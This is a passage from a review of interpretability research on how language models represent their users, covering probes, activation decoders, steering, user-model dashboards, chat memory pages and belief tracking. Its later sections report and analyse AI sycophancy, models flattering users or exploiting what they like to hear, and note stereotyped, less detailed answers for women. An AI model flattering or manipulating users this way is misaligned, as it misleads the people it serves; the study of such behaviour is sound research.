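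When users had stated no identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to undo the stereotypes by steering towards the probe's "no information" option, but this mostly failed. After stereotypically Hispanic conversations, the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned Hispanic people rose from 34% to 42%. Gemma did somewhat better on gender, where mentions of the stereotyped group fell by 5 to 7 points.

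Success would have suggested that the answers depended on a representation that the conversation had produced. The failure is harder to interpret, because adding a "no information" vector does not delete what the residual stream already contains about the group. The vector may also mark only the absence of a stated identity, since the probe learned the "no information" option from greetings in which users said nothing about themselves.

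### When the user changes

A user model should also change when a different person starts typing. A researcher tested this in a small study posted on an online forum, using Llama-3.2-3B and age probes trained on 600 of the TalkTuner conversations. Another language model wrote test conversations with five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. There were four conversations for each of the 12 possible switches. In one set the user announced the change, such as a child saying his mother was taking over the computer, and in another the new user started writing without any announcement.

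When a change of user was announced, the probe's prediction changed to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, this took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new group, and it was immediate for adolescents. A user model that updates quickly would produce these results, but so would a probe that tracks wording, since a new user brings new words and topics. A bias in the probe towards predicting "adolescent" would also explain the speed for that group.

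One test in the same study bears on the objection about content. The researcher assigned a random six-character code to each age group and asked the model to reply with the code for its user. Accuracy was low, but steering the model towards the user's true age group raised it, and steering away lowered it. Because the codes were random, a vector that only promoted age-themed words, such as those about retirement or dinosaurs, would not make the right code more likely. The vector could still have helped by making the words "older adult" stand out in the list of codes, without changing whom the model took its user to be. A third-person version, asking for the code that matches the user's grandmother, would help distinguish these explanations.

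## What the model takes the user to be, as shown by its own answers

A language model can be wrong about its user, so researchers can't check a reading of its user model just by comparing it with the facts about the user. They could ask the model, but Llama-2-Chat mostly refused to name the user's gender. Choi and colleagues instead use the model's answers to ordinary requests. A model's revealed belief is what these answers imply about the user.

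Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her weightlifting and then asks what to wear to a friend's wedding. If it recommends a suit and tie, its revealed belief is that she is a man. If she asks what gender it thinks she is, it may say it can't know. Her gender, the revealed belief and the stated answer can all differ, and the revealed belief best predicts the advice she will get next. "Belief" here means a pattern in the answers, whether or not the model is conscious.

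### From answers to a revealed belief

To find a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues add follow-up requests to a conversation, choosing ones whose answers depend on the attribute. For nationality, the user might ask where to renew a driving licence or where to travel nearby. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then acts as judge. It reads the exchange and answers a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the assistant assumed, with "none of the above" as one option. Choi and colleagues repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the judge's probabilities:

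p(a) = mean, over answers and orderings, of the judge's probability for value a

The revealed belief is the value with the highest p. If the judge gives "Japanese" an average probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.5 for another, p for "Japanese" is 0.7.

A follow-up request meant to reveal what the model assumes about the user can itself cause the assumption. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Llama also tends to assume that users live in the United States. For their training data, Choi and colleagues therefore ran each request without any information about the user and required the probability of the assumed attribute to exceed this baseline by more than 0.01. This margin is small. If the model assumes "USA" with probability 0.80 by default, a probability of 0.82 would pass.

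Consistent answers to several different requests are better evidence of what the model takes the user to be than one answer is. A mention of kimchi makes "South Korea" a more likely country name whoever the text is about, but this association alone is less likely to produce Korean answers about licences, currencies and public holidays. But in their training data, Choi and colleagues took the revealed belief from two sampled answers to a single request. For real conversations they used only two requests, one for a Wikipedia infobox (the panel of basic facts beside an article) and one for an obituary. Both are requests for a biography, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how the model would answer a request for advice.

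### Three measures

Choi and colleagues compare the revealed belief with a decoder's reading of the activations. If h stands for the activations and Â(h) for the reading, their three measures are:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How often Â(h) equals the revealed belief when nobody has altered the activations |
| Control | How often the revealed belief becomes a′ after researchers steer the activations until the decoder reads a′ |
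| Decoder-control alignment | How often Â(h′) equals the revealed belief after researchers have altered the activations to h′ |

Suppose researchers steer the decoder's reading from "female" to "male" and the model still recommends dresses. Control has failed because the answers didn't change, and alignment has failed because the decoder now reads "male" while the answers still imply "female". If a different alteration leaves both the reading and the answers at "female", control has failed but alignment is perfect, because the decoder correctly predicted that the answers wouldn't change.

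Choi and colleagues say that more than one representation could meet these criteria. Two decoders could pass while using different parts of the activations, and the model's "true" representation of an attribute may not be well defined. Choi and colleagues therefore aim only to predict the model's behaviour, including under many different interventions.

### How the decoder learns

The decoder uses the method of *LatentQA*, which adapts a technique for teaching language models to answer questions about images. The decoder receives another model's activations instead of an image. Choi and colleagues start with a copy of the subject model, the model whose activations they want to read. They give the copy a row of question marks as long as the user's message, followed by a question such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. They replace the copy's activations at the question marks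 with those recorded from the subject model, then train a small set of added weights to make the right answer more probable.

The right answers come from SynthSys, a dataset that covers 80 user attributes with between 3 and 20 values each. In each example, a system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation) reveals one attribute, and the user then asks something that depends on it. The system prompt might state that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues trained the decoder only on examples where the belief revealed by the model's answer matched the attribute in the prompt. These made up 78,964 of 399,232 examples (about one in five) for the version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 109,514 of 421,632 (about one in four) for the version with 70 billion.

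They trained on 74 attributes and held out six for testing: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status.

The decoder receives activations only from the user's message. The question about calories doesn't mention how often the user exercises, so the decoder can't find the answer in its wording. Attention must have carried the information there from the system prompt. This largely avoids the objection about wording that applies to the TalkTuner probes, but this is an easy case, because the model only has to pass on a fact that the prompt usually makes clear.

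In a second dataset, SelfDescribe, the model has to infer the user's gender, country, occupation or religion from hints. The dataset contains 4,000 short self-descriptions that language models wrote from stereotypes. In one, the user can't start the day without kimchi stew. Country, occupation and religion each have more than 60 possible values. After each description, the user asks for an infobox about themselves, and the model's entry shows its revealed belief. Choi and colleagues again kept only the descriptions that the model interpreted as intended, roughly two thirds of the total.

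The filter removes every case where the model's belief about the user differs from the intended attribute. A decoder that read the model's beliefs would therefore score the same on these two datasets as one that somehow recovered the intended attribute. Telling the two decoders apart requires conversations in which the model is wrong about the user.

### Gender in real conversations

Choi and colleagues used PRISM conversations with real participants to look for both Llama models' revealed beliefs about five user attributes. They succeeded only for gender, and only in the 8B model. In every other case, each request they tried was heavily biased towards some answer. They kept a conversation if the infobox and obituary the model wrote implied the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

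On PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model matched the user's true gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73%. If both decoder scores come from the same conversations, the decoder matched the model's belief when that belief was wrong in at least 12% of them, the difference between 73% and 61%. A decoder that reads the model's representation of the user should do this. One that only predicts gender from the conversation should not, unless it makes its predictions the same way the model does.

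The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on true labels from PRISM itself. Chen et al. and Neplenbroek et al. trained their probes on the stated or intended attribute, so this comparison suggests that such probes can miss part of what the model later acts on. However, the probe read only the last five tokens before the answer, at one middle layer, while the decoder read the user's whole last message.

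As with the Reddit result, the 73% is hard to judge without knowing the proportions, which here are the shares of users the model took to be men and women.

A similar point applies to the 70B model, whose decoder identified the true gender with an accuracy of 0.47. The model itself scored 0.26 when asked an open question and 0.06 when asked a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But if nearly all the participants are men or women, always naming the more common gender would score about 0.5, so 0.47 is not evidence that the decoder can tell them apart. A model that couldn't tell men from women would also score about 0.5 if it had to choose between them, so a score of 0.06 means that the model almost always chose something else. The larger model therefore avoids naming a gender, possibly because of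 how Meta trained it rather than because of its size. All three scores measure accuracy against the true gender, so they can't show whether the decoder reads what the 70B model takes the user to be.

For one attribute in one model, Choi and colleagues have therefore separated what the model believes about the user from what is true, but they have not done this for any of the user's values. Religion, the attribute in their test sets closest to a value, appears only in the synthetic data, where belief and fact agree by construction.

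### A good reader that cannot steer

Choi and colleagues built two main versions of the decoder for the 8B model, and neither was clearly better at reading the residual stream. One reads it only at layer 15, a middle layer, and the other reads it at every layer.

To test whether they could control the subject model's belief about the user, Choi and colleagues used the decoder to work out how to change the model's activations. GPT-5.1 wrote ten questions and answers that fitted the target, for example that the assistant thinks the user lives in Lebanon. The researchers then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each in the direction that made the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the altered activations back into the subject model and checked its revealed belief.

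On SelfDescribe, both decoders' readings moved to the target. With the all-layer decoder, the subject model's answers also moved to the target, but more gradually, for gender and for most pairs of countries, occupations and religions. With the single-layer decoder, the answers moved much less, and both control and alignment were poor for every attribute. These tests were small, with at most ten descriptions per pair of values and seven pairs per attribute other than gender.

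One possible reason is that, by layer 15, attention has already copied information about the user from the message to later positions. Changing the message's activations at that layer doesn't undo those copies, so the model can still answer from them.

A third version of the decoder suggests that this is not the whole explanation. It reads the keys and values, the vectors through which attention passes information from one position to later ones, at every layer. Everything the answer takes from the user's message passes through these vectors, so changing them should in principle be enough to change any answer. This version read about as well as the others but could not control the model either. The 20 steps probably found a change that produced the intended decoder output but hardly affected what the subject model uses, although steps of a different size might have worked better.

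The decoder's results also depended on its training data. Choi and colleagues retrained it on the more general questions from the original *LatentQA* study. This version read SelfDescribe almost perfectly, better than the decoder trained on SynthSys, but was worse at control. Leaving out the filter for revealed beliefs made reading somewhat worse but hardly changed control.

High reading accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that changing what the decoder reads will change the model's answers. A further experiment with neurons shows that the single-layer decoder's readings may have been correct despite its failure.

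Alignment was weaker for country, occupation and religion than for gender, but part of the difference may come from how Choi and colleagues calculated it for these experiments. They multiplied the subject model's probability by the decoder's at each of the 20 steps and averaged the products. If both probabilities were 0.5 throughout, they would agree perfectly but score only 0.25. The score is high only when both probabilities are high, which is harder when an attribute has 62 possible values. It also falls when the subject model's probability changes more slowly than the decoder's.

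### Checking the decoder against neurons

Steering a model with the decoder and then using the same decoder to check what changed is partly circular, so Choi and colleagues also changed the model without using the decoder. They used the circuit-tracing method of Arora and colleagues, which estimates how much each MLP neuron contributes to the model's next word. For each country, they applied the method to descriptions of users from that country and chose a set of neurons by hand from the influential ones it identified. They chose 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

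They then pushed these neurons towards extreme values while the 8B model processed the user's message, without changing the text. For example, they could strengthen the France neurons while the model processed a message about a Korean breakfast. The harder they pushed, the more probable the chosen country became in the infobox. The decoder's reading followed the infobox reasonably closely, although it hadn't been trained on such interventions. The single-layer decoder followed it as closely as the all-layer one, so what it read changed with the model's answers, even though it couldn't be used to change them.

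The text was the same with and without the push, so the decoder can't have been relying on the user's words alone. But the experiment covers only three countries, and as with probe steering, pushing the neurons for France could add French themes to the model's representation of the message rather than change its representation of the user. A request for a biography would produce "France" in either case.

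Arora and colleagues apply their method to gender in the same 8B model. A user mentions a gender-stereotyped activity, such as lifting heavy weights, and asks for an infobox. The researchers write the answer up to the gender field, so that the model has to state the user's gender next, and trace the circuit of neurons that contribute to that word. They call the dataset relatively contrived.

Each neuron is scored by its AUROC, the probability that it contributes more to the answer for a random user of one gender than for a random user of another. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's contributions don't distinguish the groups, and values near 0 or 1 mean they distinguish them well. One neuron in layer 24, automatically described as "presence of specific gender markers", separated men from the others perfectly. It supplied about 5.2% of the output score for male users and 1.0% for the rest. The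 best neuron for women had an AUROC of 0.90, and one for non-binary users, linked to gender identity and pronouns, reached 0.999.

A high or low AUROC doesn't establish that a neuron represents gender. Seven of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users are also on a list that Arora and colleagues excluded from their other circuits, because those neurons are active in every dataset and seem to carry no useful information about the task. These seven presumably stand out because their share of the total contribution shrinks when other neurons contribute more. The neuron in layer 24 of 32 may be helping to produce the word "Male" rather than representing the user. Choi and colleagues' experiment is less open to this second objection because they changed the neurons only at the positions of the user's message, so any effect on the answer had to start there.

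Arora and colleagues also report that the model's inferences about its user are not stored at a fixed token position, so a probe trained at one position may miss an inference stored at another. This favours decoders that read a whole message, and it makes a poor probe score weak evidence that the model has inferred nothing.

### Reading an inference or making one

An activation decoder is itself a language model, so it can make its own inferences. If the activations encode only that the user has been talking about weightlifting, the decoder could infer that the user is a man, even if the subject model had not yet done so. Choi and colleagues' decoder begins as a copy of the subject model, so it probably shares that model's stereotypes. Its answers would then tend to match the revealed belief, including the mistakes, because the subject model would make the same guess when asked for an infobox.

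The decoder did better than direct questions on PRISM, but this doesn't show that it was reading an inference the model had already made. The model tends not to name a gender when asked directly, and training the copy to answer such questions would remove that tendency. A more informative comparison would train another copy on the same questions and answers but give it the text of the user's message instead of the activations. If that copy predicted the revealed belief in PRISM equally well, there would be no reason to think the decoder was reading an existing inference.

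*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It describes a decoder that receives another model's activations through a trained adapter. The researchers compared the full system with the fine-tuned decoder without the adapter. Fine-tuning alone brought much of the improvement on tasks that resemble classification, apparently because the decoder learned the format and typical patterns of the answers. It was much weaker at retrieving facts or summarising a text, which require information about the particular input. A multiple-choice question about the user's gender is a classification task, so part of a decoder's accuracy on it could come from fine-tuning alone. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the response to the neuron interventions shows that the activations matter, but not how much they add to the accuracy on real conversations.

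A decoder's evidence is easier to inspect when the decoder receives less information. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put an encoder between the subject model and the decoder. The encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without seeing the question. The decoder then answers from those concepts alone. Huang and colleagues first trained both parts to predict web text from the activations of the text before it, then trained the decoder on SynthSys with gender and age held out. With enough web-text training, it answered questions about gender and age roughly as well as a *LatentQA* decoder that read the full residual stream.

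In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the system prompt implies that the user is male, and the user asks about signs of a hormonal imbalance. The relevant active concepts have the automatic descriptions "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Such descriptions are often imprecise, and the concepts may stand for something broader. But a decoder could answer "male" from an association with men's names, without any concept for the user being a man. The filtered training data can't prevent this, because the revealed-belief labels specify only what the decoder should answer, not which information in the activations it should use. Huang and colleagues also describe these labels as noisy.

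Natural language autoencoders need no such labels. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The first model is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original. Each vector comes from a single token position in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Researchers don't choose the questions, so a description could reveal an inference about the user that they hadn't thought to look for.

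One of the paper's tests uses English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. Knowing a writer's native language could help a model predict the next word, but a chat assistant has probably not learned to state it. A correct description would show that the method can put such information into words, but not that the model acts on it. To test whether it does, researchers could follow each essay with a request for help with common grammatical mistakes and check whether the model's answer fits the native language in the description, especially when the description is wrong.

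## Dashboards that show users what the model infers about them

TalkTuner, the dashboard that Chen and colleagues built on their probes, shows the user model beside the chat. It covers four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each has a bar showing the probe's confidence in its current reading and a breakdown into subcategories, which for age are child, adolescent, adult and older adult. All four start as "unknown", and TalkTuner updates them after every turn.

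A user who disagrees with a reading can pin the attribute to a different value and regenerate the answer. Pinning steers the model with the control probe for the chosen value. In the researchers' demonstration, the chatbot recommended more masculine clothes after the user set the gender to male. A user can also pin a false value to see what the chatbot would tell someone else.

The bars are harder to interpret than they look. A probe turns any activations into a number, and the TalkTuner probes have no category for too little information, so the "unknown" shown at the start comes from the interface's designers rather than a probe. Very small cues can then move the bars. In *Inside the Black Box*, an article for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Weaver (2025) reports that "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio might be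 enough for "older adult". The bars and pins use different probes, so a bar can be correct even when the matching pin has little effect.

### What people made of TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues tried the dashboard with 19 people, mostly from science and technology. Each participant took part in every condition, so differences between people could not distort the comparison.

The displayed user model became more accurate as the conversations went on. After six turns it matched the participants' age, gender and education in 78% of cases on average, compared with at least 94% for the reading probes on role-played conversations. Picking subcategories at random would score about 36%, but people in a study like this are often similar in age and education, so always showing the most common group could score much higher. If, say, 17 of the 19 participants were adults, 17 had been to college and 10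 were women, a display that always showed a college-educated adult woman would score 77%. A display that started at "unknown" and then settled on the most common group would also improve over the turns. To judge the 78%, one would need to know how well a display fixed on the most common group would score for the same participants.

In interviews afterwards, eight of the 19 participants said they were surprised that a user model existed and that it was so accurate. Nine found the dashboard engaging or interesting, seven said it made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it in future. These figures count only the people who expressed each view, so the rest did not necessarily disagree. The figures are also very imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for eleven out of 19 (58%) runs from about 34% to 80%, and it does not account for how unusual the sample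 was.

Participants based their trust in the chatbot on how accurate its user model was, but that accuracy is a poor guide to whether they should believe its answers. A chatbot can correctly infer a user's income and give a worse answer because of it, such as the false one about flights to Hawaii.

The dashboard also helped participants notice stereotyped behaviour, such as shorter and less detailed answers for women than for men. This often lowered their trust, which seems reasonable. But a participant who finds such a difference by pinning the gender has seen only the effect of a steering vector. To confirm the bias, researchers would have to compare unsteered answers to women and men who ask for the same thing.

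Some participants were uncomfortable. One pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not like having to mark themselves as "low". According to Weaver, some felt the system was watching them, although one user reasoned that if the user model was always there anyway, it was better to see and adjust it. The readings could also be valuable to someone other than the user. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's sales chatbot, which by the end of a casual conversation might have a firm idea of how much the buyer is ready to spend. The dealer could use that estimate to raise the price, though the buyer could correct it if they could see it.

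### Memory pages and inferred profiles

The large commercial assistants now also have pages about the user, but these show stored text rather than activations. In June 2026 OpenAI began to give ChatGPT users a memory summary, which the system writes in the background from past chats. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes the company's explanation that the earlier list of saved memories often became stale and could contradict itself. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) notes that the new summary can include things the user never typed.

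ChatGPT users can correct the summary or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete its source. ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or an email that contributed to it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not include every factor that shaped the answer.

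Google's Gemini has a similar summary, which Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes as bullet points on the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. According to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*, users can ask Gemini in plain language to remove something, such as an old phone number, and can look through past changes.

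Anthropic shows users what Claude remembers, topic by topic, and lets them edit or delete it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't store subjects considered sensitive, such as health or beliefs, by default. This limits what the system keeps, so if a model infers someone's religion during a conversation, the memory page may not show it. TalkTuner has the opposite limitation, since it shows what the model infers about the user in the current conversation but keeps no record of where the cues came from.

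Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, similarly separate memory from inference. If Alice asks ChatGPT to help with an email requesting sick leave, her request is a fact that the system can store. A model could then infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health. To find out how people react to such inferences, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to extract facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draw inferences from those facts. Each inference links back to the messages it came from.

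Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They picked about half of these because they stood out, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive, so the sample wasn't random. Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising.

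Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were of little use to the system, and one person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Comfort depended more on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf.

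### What a truthful display would show

A dashboard can describe a user correctly and still mislead her about why the chatbot answered as it did. Suppose a 70-year-old mentions her grandchildren and then asks how to reset a router. The bar for age moves to "older adult", and the answer is in very simple words. She may conclude that the chatbot is talking down to her because of her age. But the probe may have picked up on the mention of grandchildren without her age having any effect on the answer. The chatbot may explain routers this way to everyone.

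The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built illustrates the same problem in text. A separate process drew its inferences from the chat history after the conversations ended. A participant can recognise herself in an inference that ChatGPT never made, or made but never used. The 77% figure reflects how participants see themselves and doesn't describe how ChatGPT works.

The display can also accurately show a model's mistaken belief about the user, as with the father who asks about dresses for his daughter. A dashboard is most useful in such cases, because the user can correct the mistake before it affects the next answer. It therefore needs to match the model's revealed belief, even when that belief is wrong.

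So the 78% from the TalkTuner study can't measure how accurately the display showed what the model inferred. When a bar was wrong about a participant, the probe had either misread the model or correctly read the model's mistake. The researchers would need to know the chatbot's revealed belief to tell which.

A dashboard can correctly show what the model inferred about a user without showing whether that attribute affected a particular answer. It could test this by regenerating the answer with the attribute set to a different value and marking what changed. TalkTuner's users can already do this by hand, one attribute at a time. The result would depend on how well the steering works, but users would learn more from it than from a bar showing the attribute at 90%.

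### From age to values

People know their own age, so they can easily check a bar showing the model's estimate of it. What they want from a conversation, or care about more generally, is harder to show on a bar. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score what a user was looking for on nine scales from 0 to 1, including validation and objectivity. One user asked whether they had been wrong to tell a colleague that being fat is unhealthy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 0.6 for seeking validation and 0.8 for objectivity.

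Both scores could be right, because people often want reassurance and an honest opinion at once, whereas a person has only one age. But two bars at 0.6 and 0.8 don't show which one the model will prioritize if the honest opinion is that the user was wrong. A display of values would have to show how the model resolves such conflicts, which again means showing what changes in the answer.

The label on a bar can also be misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained probes on these scores and used them for steering. Steering towards a user who seeks objectivity made the answers more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On a dashboard with this control, someone who wanted a frank opinion and turned up "seeks objectivity" could get more flattery. They couldn't tell this from the bar, because it would move as they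 intended.

A tool that infers values also has to identify who holds each value and for how long. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the tool treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another case, it treated a single request as a lasting habit. A display of values could easily make the same mistakes with a lawyer who asks for the best arguments for a client, or with someone who wants a cheap hotel just once.

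A dashboard bar reading "cares about animals: 80%" could even reflect one of the model's own goals rather than the user's values. The user could then reject the reading as wrong about them without realizing that it describes the model.

### Would a fully informed user approve?

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. They are concerned about how chat models are trained, because training rewards answers that people rate highly. A model that represents its user well can earn a high rating by giving a more suitable answer or by exploiting what that user likes to hear and fails to check. A display of the user model would help people tell which is happening.

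Flattery is a hard case for this rule. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his dull first novel, and the chatbot calls it gripping because it represents him as wanting praise. If he wanted an honest opinion, he would object when he learned why the chatbot had praised it, and the rule gives the right result. Cheng and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch may be common. For the same question, people more often expect objective information from an AI than from another person, while models often assume that users are seeking validation.

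Now suppose he does prefer praise. If he asks for encouragement and knows he is getting it, he can endorse it with full information, and there is little to object to. But he may want praise he can believe. Then the information spoils what he wanted, because "gripping" is worth nothing to him once he knows the chatbot would have said it about any manuscript. He might approve of a general policy of kindness beforehand, but not of this particular answer when he sees the honest one beside it. The rule doesn't specify whether to ask him about the policy or the answer.

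The second question seems better for factual claims. The man may be about to send the novel to fifty agents, and his general liking for praise is no evidence that he would accept a false belief about its chances. A dashboard could also help him answer this question. If the control worked as labeled, he could turn down the "wants praise" bar and regenerate the answer to see what the flattery had replaced, though seeing the bar alone would not make him fully informed.

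Some flattery would still pass the rule. A user who asks whether he was right to shout at his partner might read both answers and sincerely prefer the one that takes his side, perhaps because he has come to expect it after months of agreeable answers. His endorsement would satisfy the rule, even though the answer also affects his partner, who had no say in it. Choi and colleagues call it only a rule of thumb, and it works best when the user is the one harmed by a bad answer.

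## The user's beliefs and the model's own beliefs

A language model can represent a user's belief without treating it as true. If a user thinks the shops are open on a public holiday, a good assistant should keep track of the mistake and still say that they are closed. The same separation matters for values, but beliefs are easier to study because researchers can write a story in which a character is wrong. The correct answer about what the character believes then differs from the correct answer about what is true.

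### One story with two right answers

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked in language models' activations for both what a character believes and what is actually true. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and labelled it true or false from Noor's point of view and again from that of an all-knowing reader.

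| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The two labels agree in two of the four cases, so a probe that had learned only what is true in the story would be right about Noor half the time, which is chance. Choi and colleagues' filtered synthetic data did not allow this test.

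An attention block contains many attention heads, each of which separately moves information between token positions. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the output of every head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement. Probes for the reader's label were accurate on many heads, and the best reached 97.8%. But probes for the character's label were at chance on most heads, and the best reached 78.3%.

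The reader's label is easier to predict because the swap is the last thing to happen to the milk, so a head that matched the statement against the most recent change would get it right. To predict Noor's label, the model has to combine two facts: whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. If a head merely carried both facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, because no weighted sum of the two facts fits all four. It would get every case right for one version of the story and half of them for the other. The best head scored slightly above 75%, and its accuracy was more even across the two versions, at 80.7% when the character's belief was true and 76.2% when it was false. This suggests that the model had partly worked out what the character believes. But the margin over 75% is small for the best of about a thousand heads, and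 the researchers estimated its uncertainty from repeated splits of the same stories.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both labels at once, as one of the four combinations in the table. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination corresponds to one row, and a linear probe with four outputs can identify the row from the two separate facts. The probe could therefore succeed even if the head contained nothing about what Noor believes.

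### Steering towards the character's belief

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by steering 16 heads while the model answered questions such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The most effective direction came from the four-way probe and pointed towards "true for the character, false for the reader". The table shows the share of questions that two chat models answered correctly.

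| Model | Steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | Probe for the character's label | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Four-way probe | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Four-way probe | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

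Steering made Mistral much better at attributing false beliefs, while steering in random directions had almost no effect. With steering, DeepSeek improved on stories where the character missed the change but got worse on stories where the character saw it, and the share of stories it got right in both versions stayed almost the same.

The four-way direction can also be interpreted another way, because "true for the character, false for the reader" describes only the last row of the first table, where Noor did not see the swap. Adding this direction may signal to later layers that the character missed something, and those layers then compute her belief in the usual way. That would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it when the character did see the change. Both models showed this pattern, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to invalid answers. The model uses the information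 under either interpretation, but only the first involves a stored belief.

Steering along this direction also improved accuracy on false beliefs in related tasks. When Mistral had to predict what a mistaken character would do next, accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a false belief from the character's behaviour, accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. On ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the steering did not make the model better or worse at everything.

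### Size, training and wording

Mistral's difficulty with false beliefs is typical of small models from that period. GPT-4 scored 0.98 on the same false-belief questions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on short stories in which an observer sees one of two people paint a cup. Three models with 3 billion parameters did not reliably track the observer's belief, while three with 7 billion did.

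*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed two families of models through training. Success on false-belief questions required both a large enough model and enough training text, and it appeared relatively late. The additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant helped most when the story left the false belief implicit.

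*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2024) probed internal representations of beliefs in language models of different sizes. A related workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024), reports that these representations improve with model size and, more importantly, with fine-tuning. They are also sensitive to changes in prompt wording, even changes that should help, so a reading of someone's belief can change even if the belief stays the same.

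What one person believes can also affect what a model says another person believes. Rivière and colleagues used stories with two characters, one of whom always knows where an object is. When they asked a 13-billion-parameter model what this character knew, its answers still depended on what the other character knew. A model that confuses two characters could confuse a user with someone the user is describing.

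### How a model keeps belief and reality apart

Steele and colleagues studied the mechanism with pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small set of directions that controls which colour the model names. They tested each set by copying in the activations along those directions from a run with another colour and checking whether the answer changed to that colour.

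The directions that controlled the model's answers about Anna's belief also controlled its answers about reality, at roughly 90% of their full effect. The model therefore seems to store a colour in the same form whether it is the actual colour or the one someone believes. Steele and colleagues call this shared store a value slot, where "value" means the colour, not something a person cares about.

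A second set of directions, at the end of the question where the model is about to answer, separates belief from reality. The researchers copied these directions from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it to be. If the copy had carried a colour, the model would have named the colour from the other text. A separate set of directions switched answers from belief to reality. Removing the belief directions from ordinary runs of one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to none, so the model depends on them even without steering.

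Sometimes the story doesn't say what a character believes, and the model has to infer it from what the character saw. Steele and colleagues credit *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) with identifying how this works. When the model is asked about the character's belief, its attention goes back to the action the character observed and retrieves the result. In Steele and colleagues' own test, changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases.

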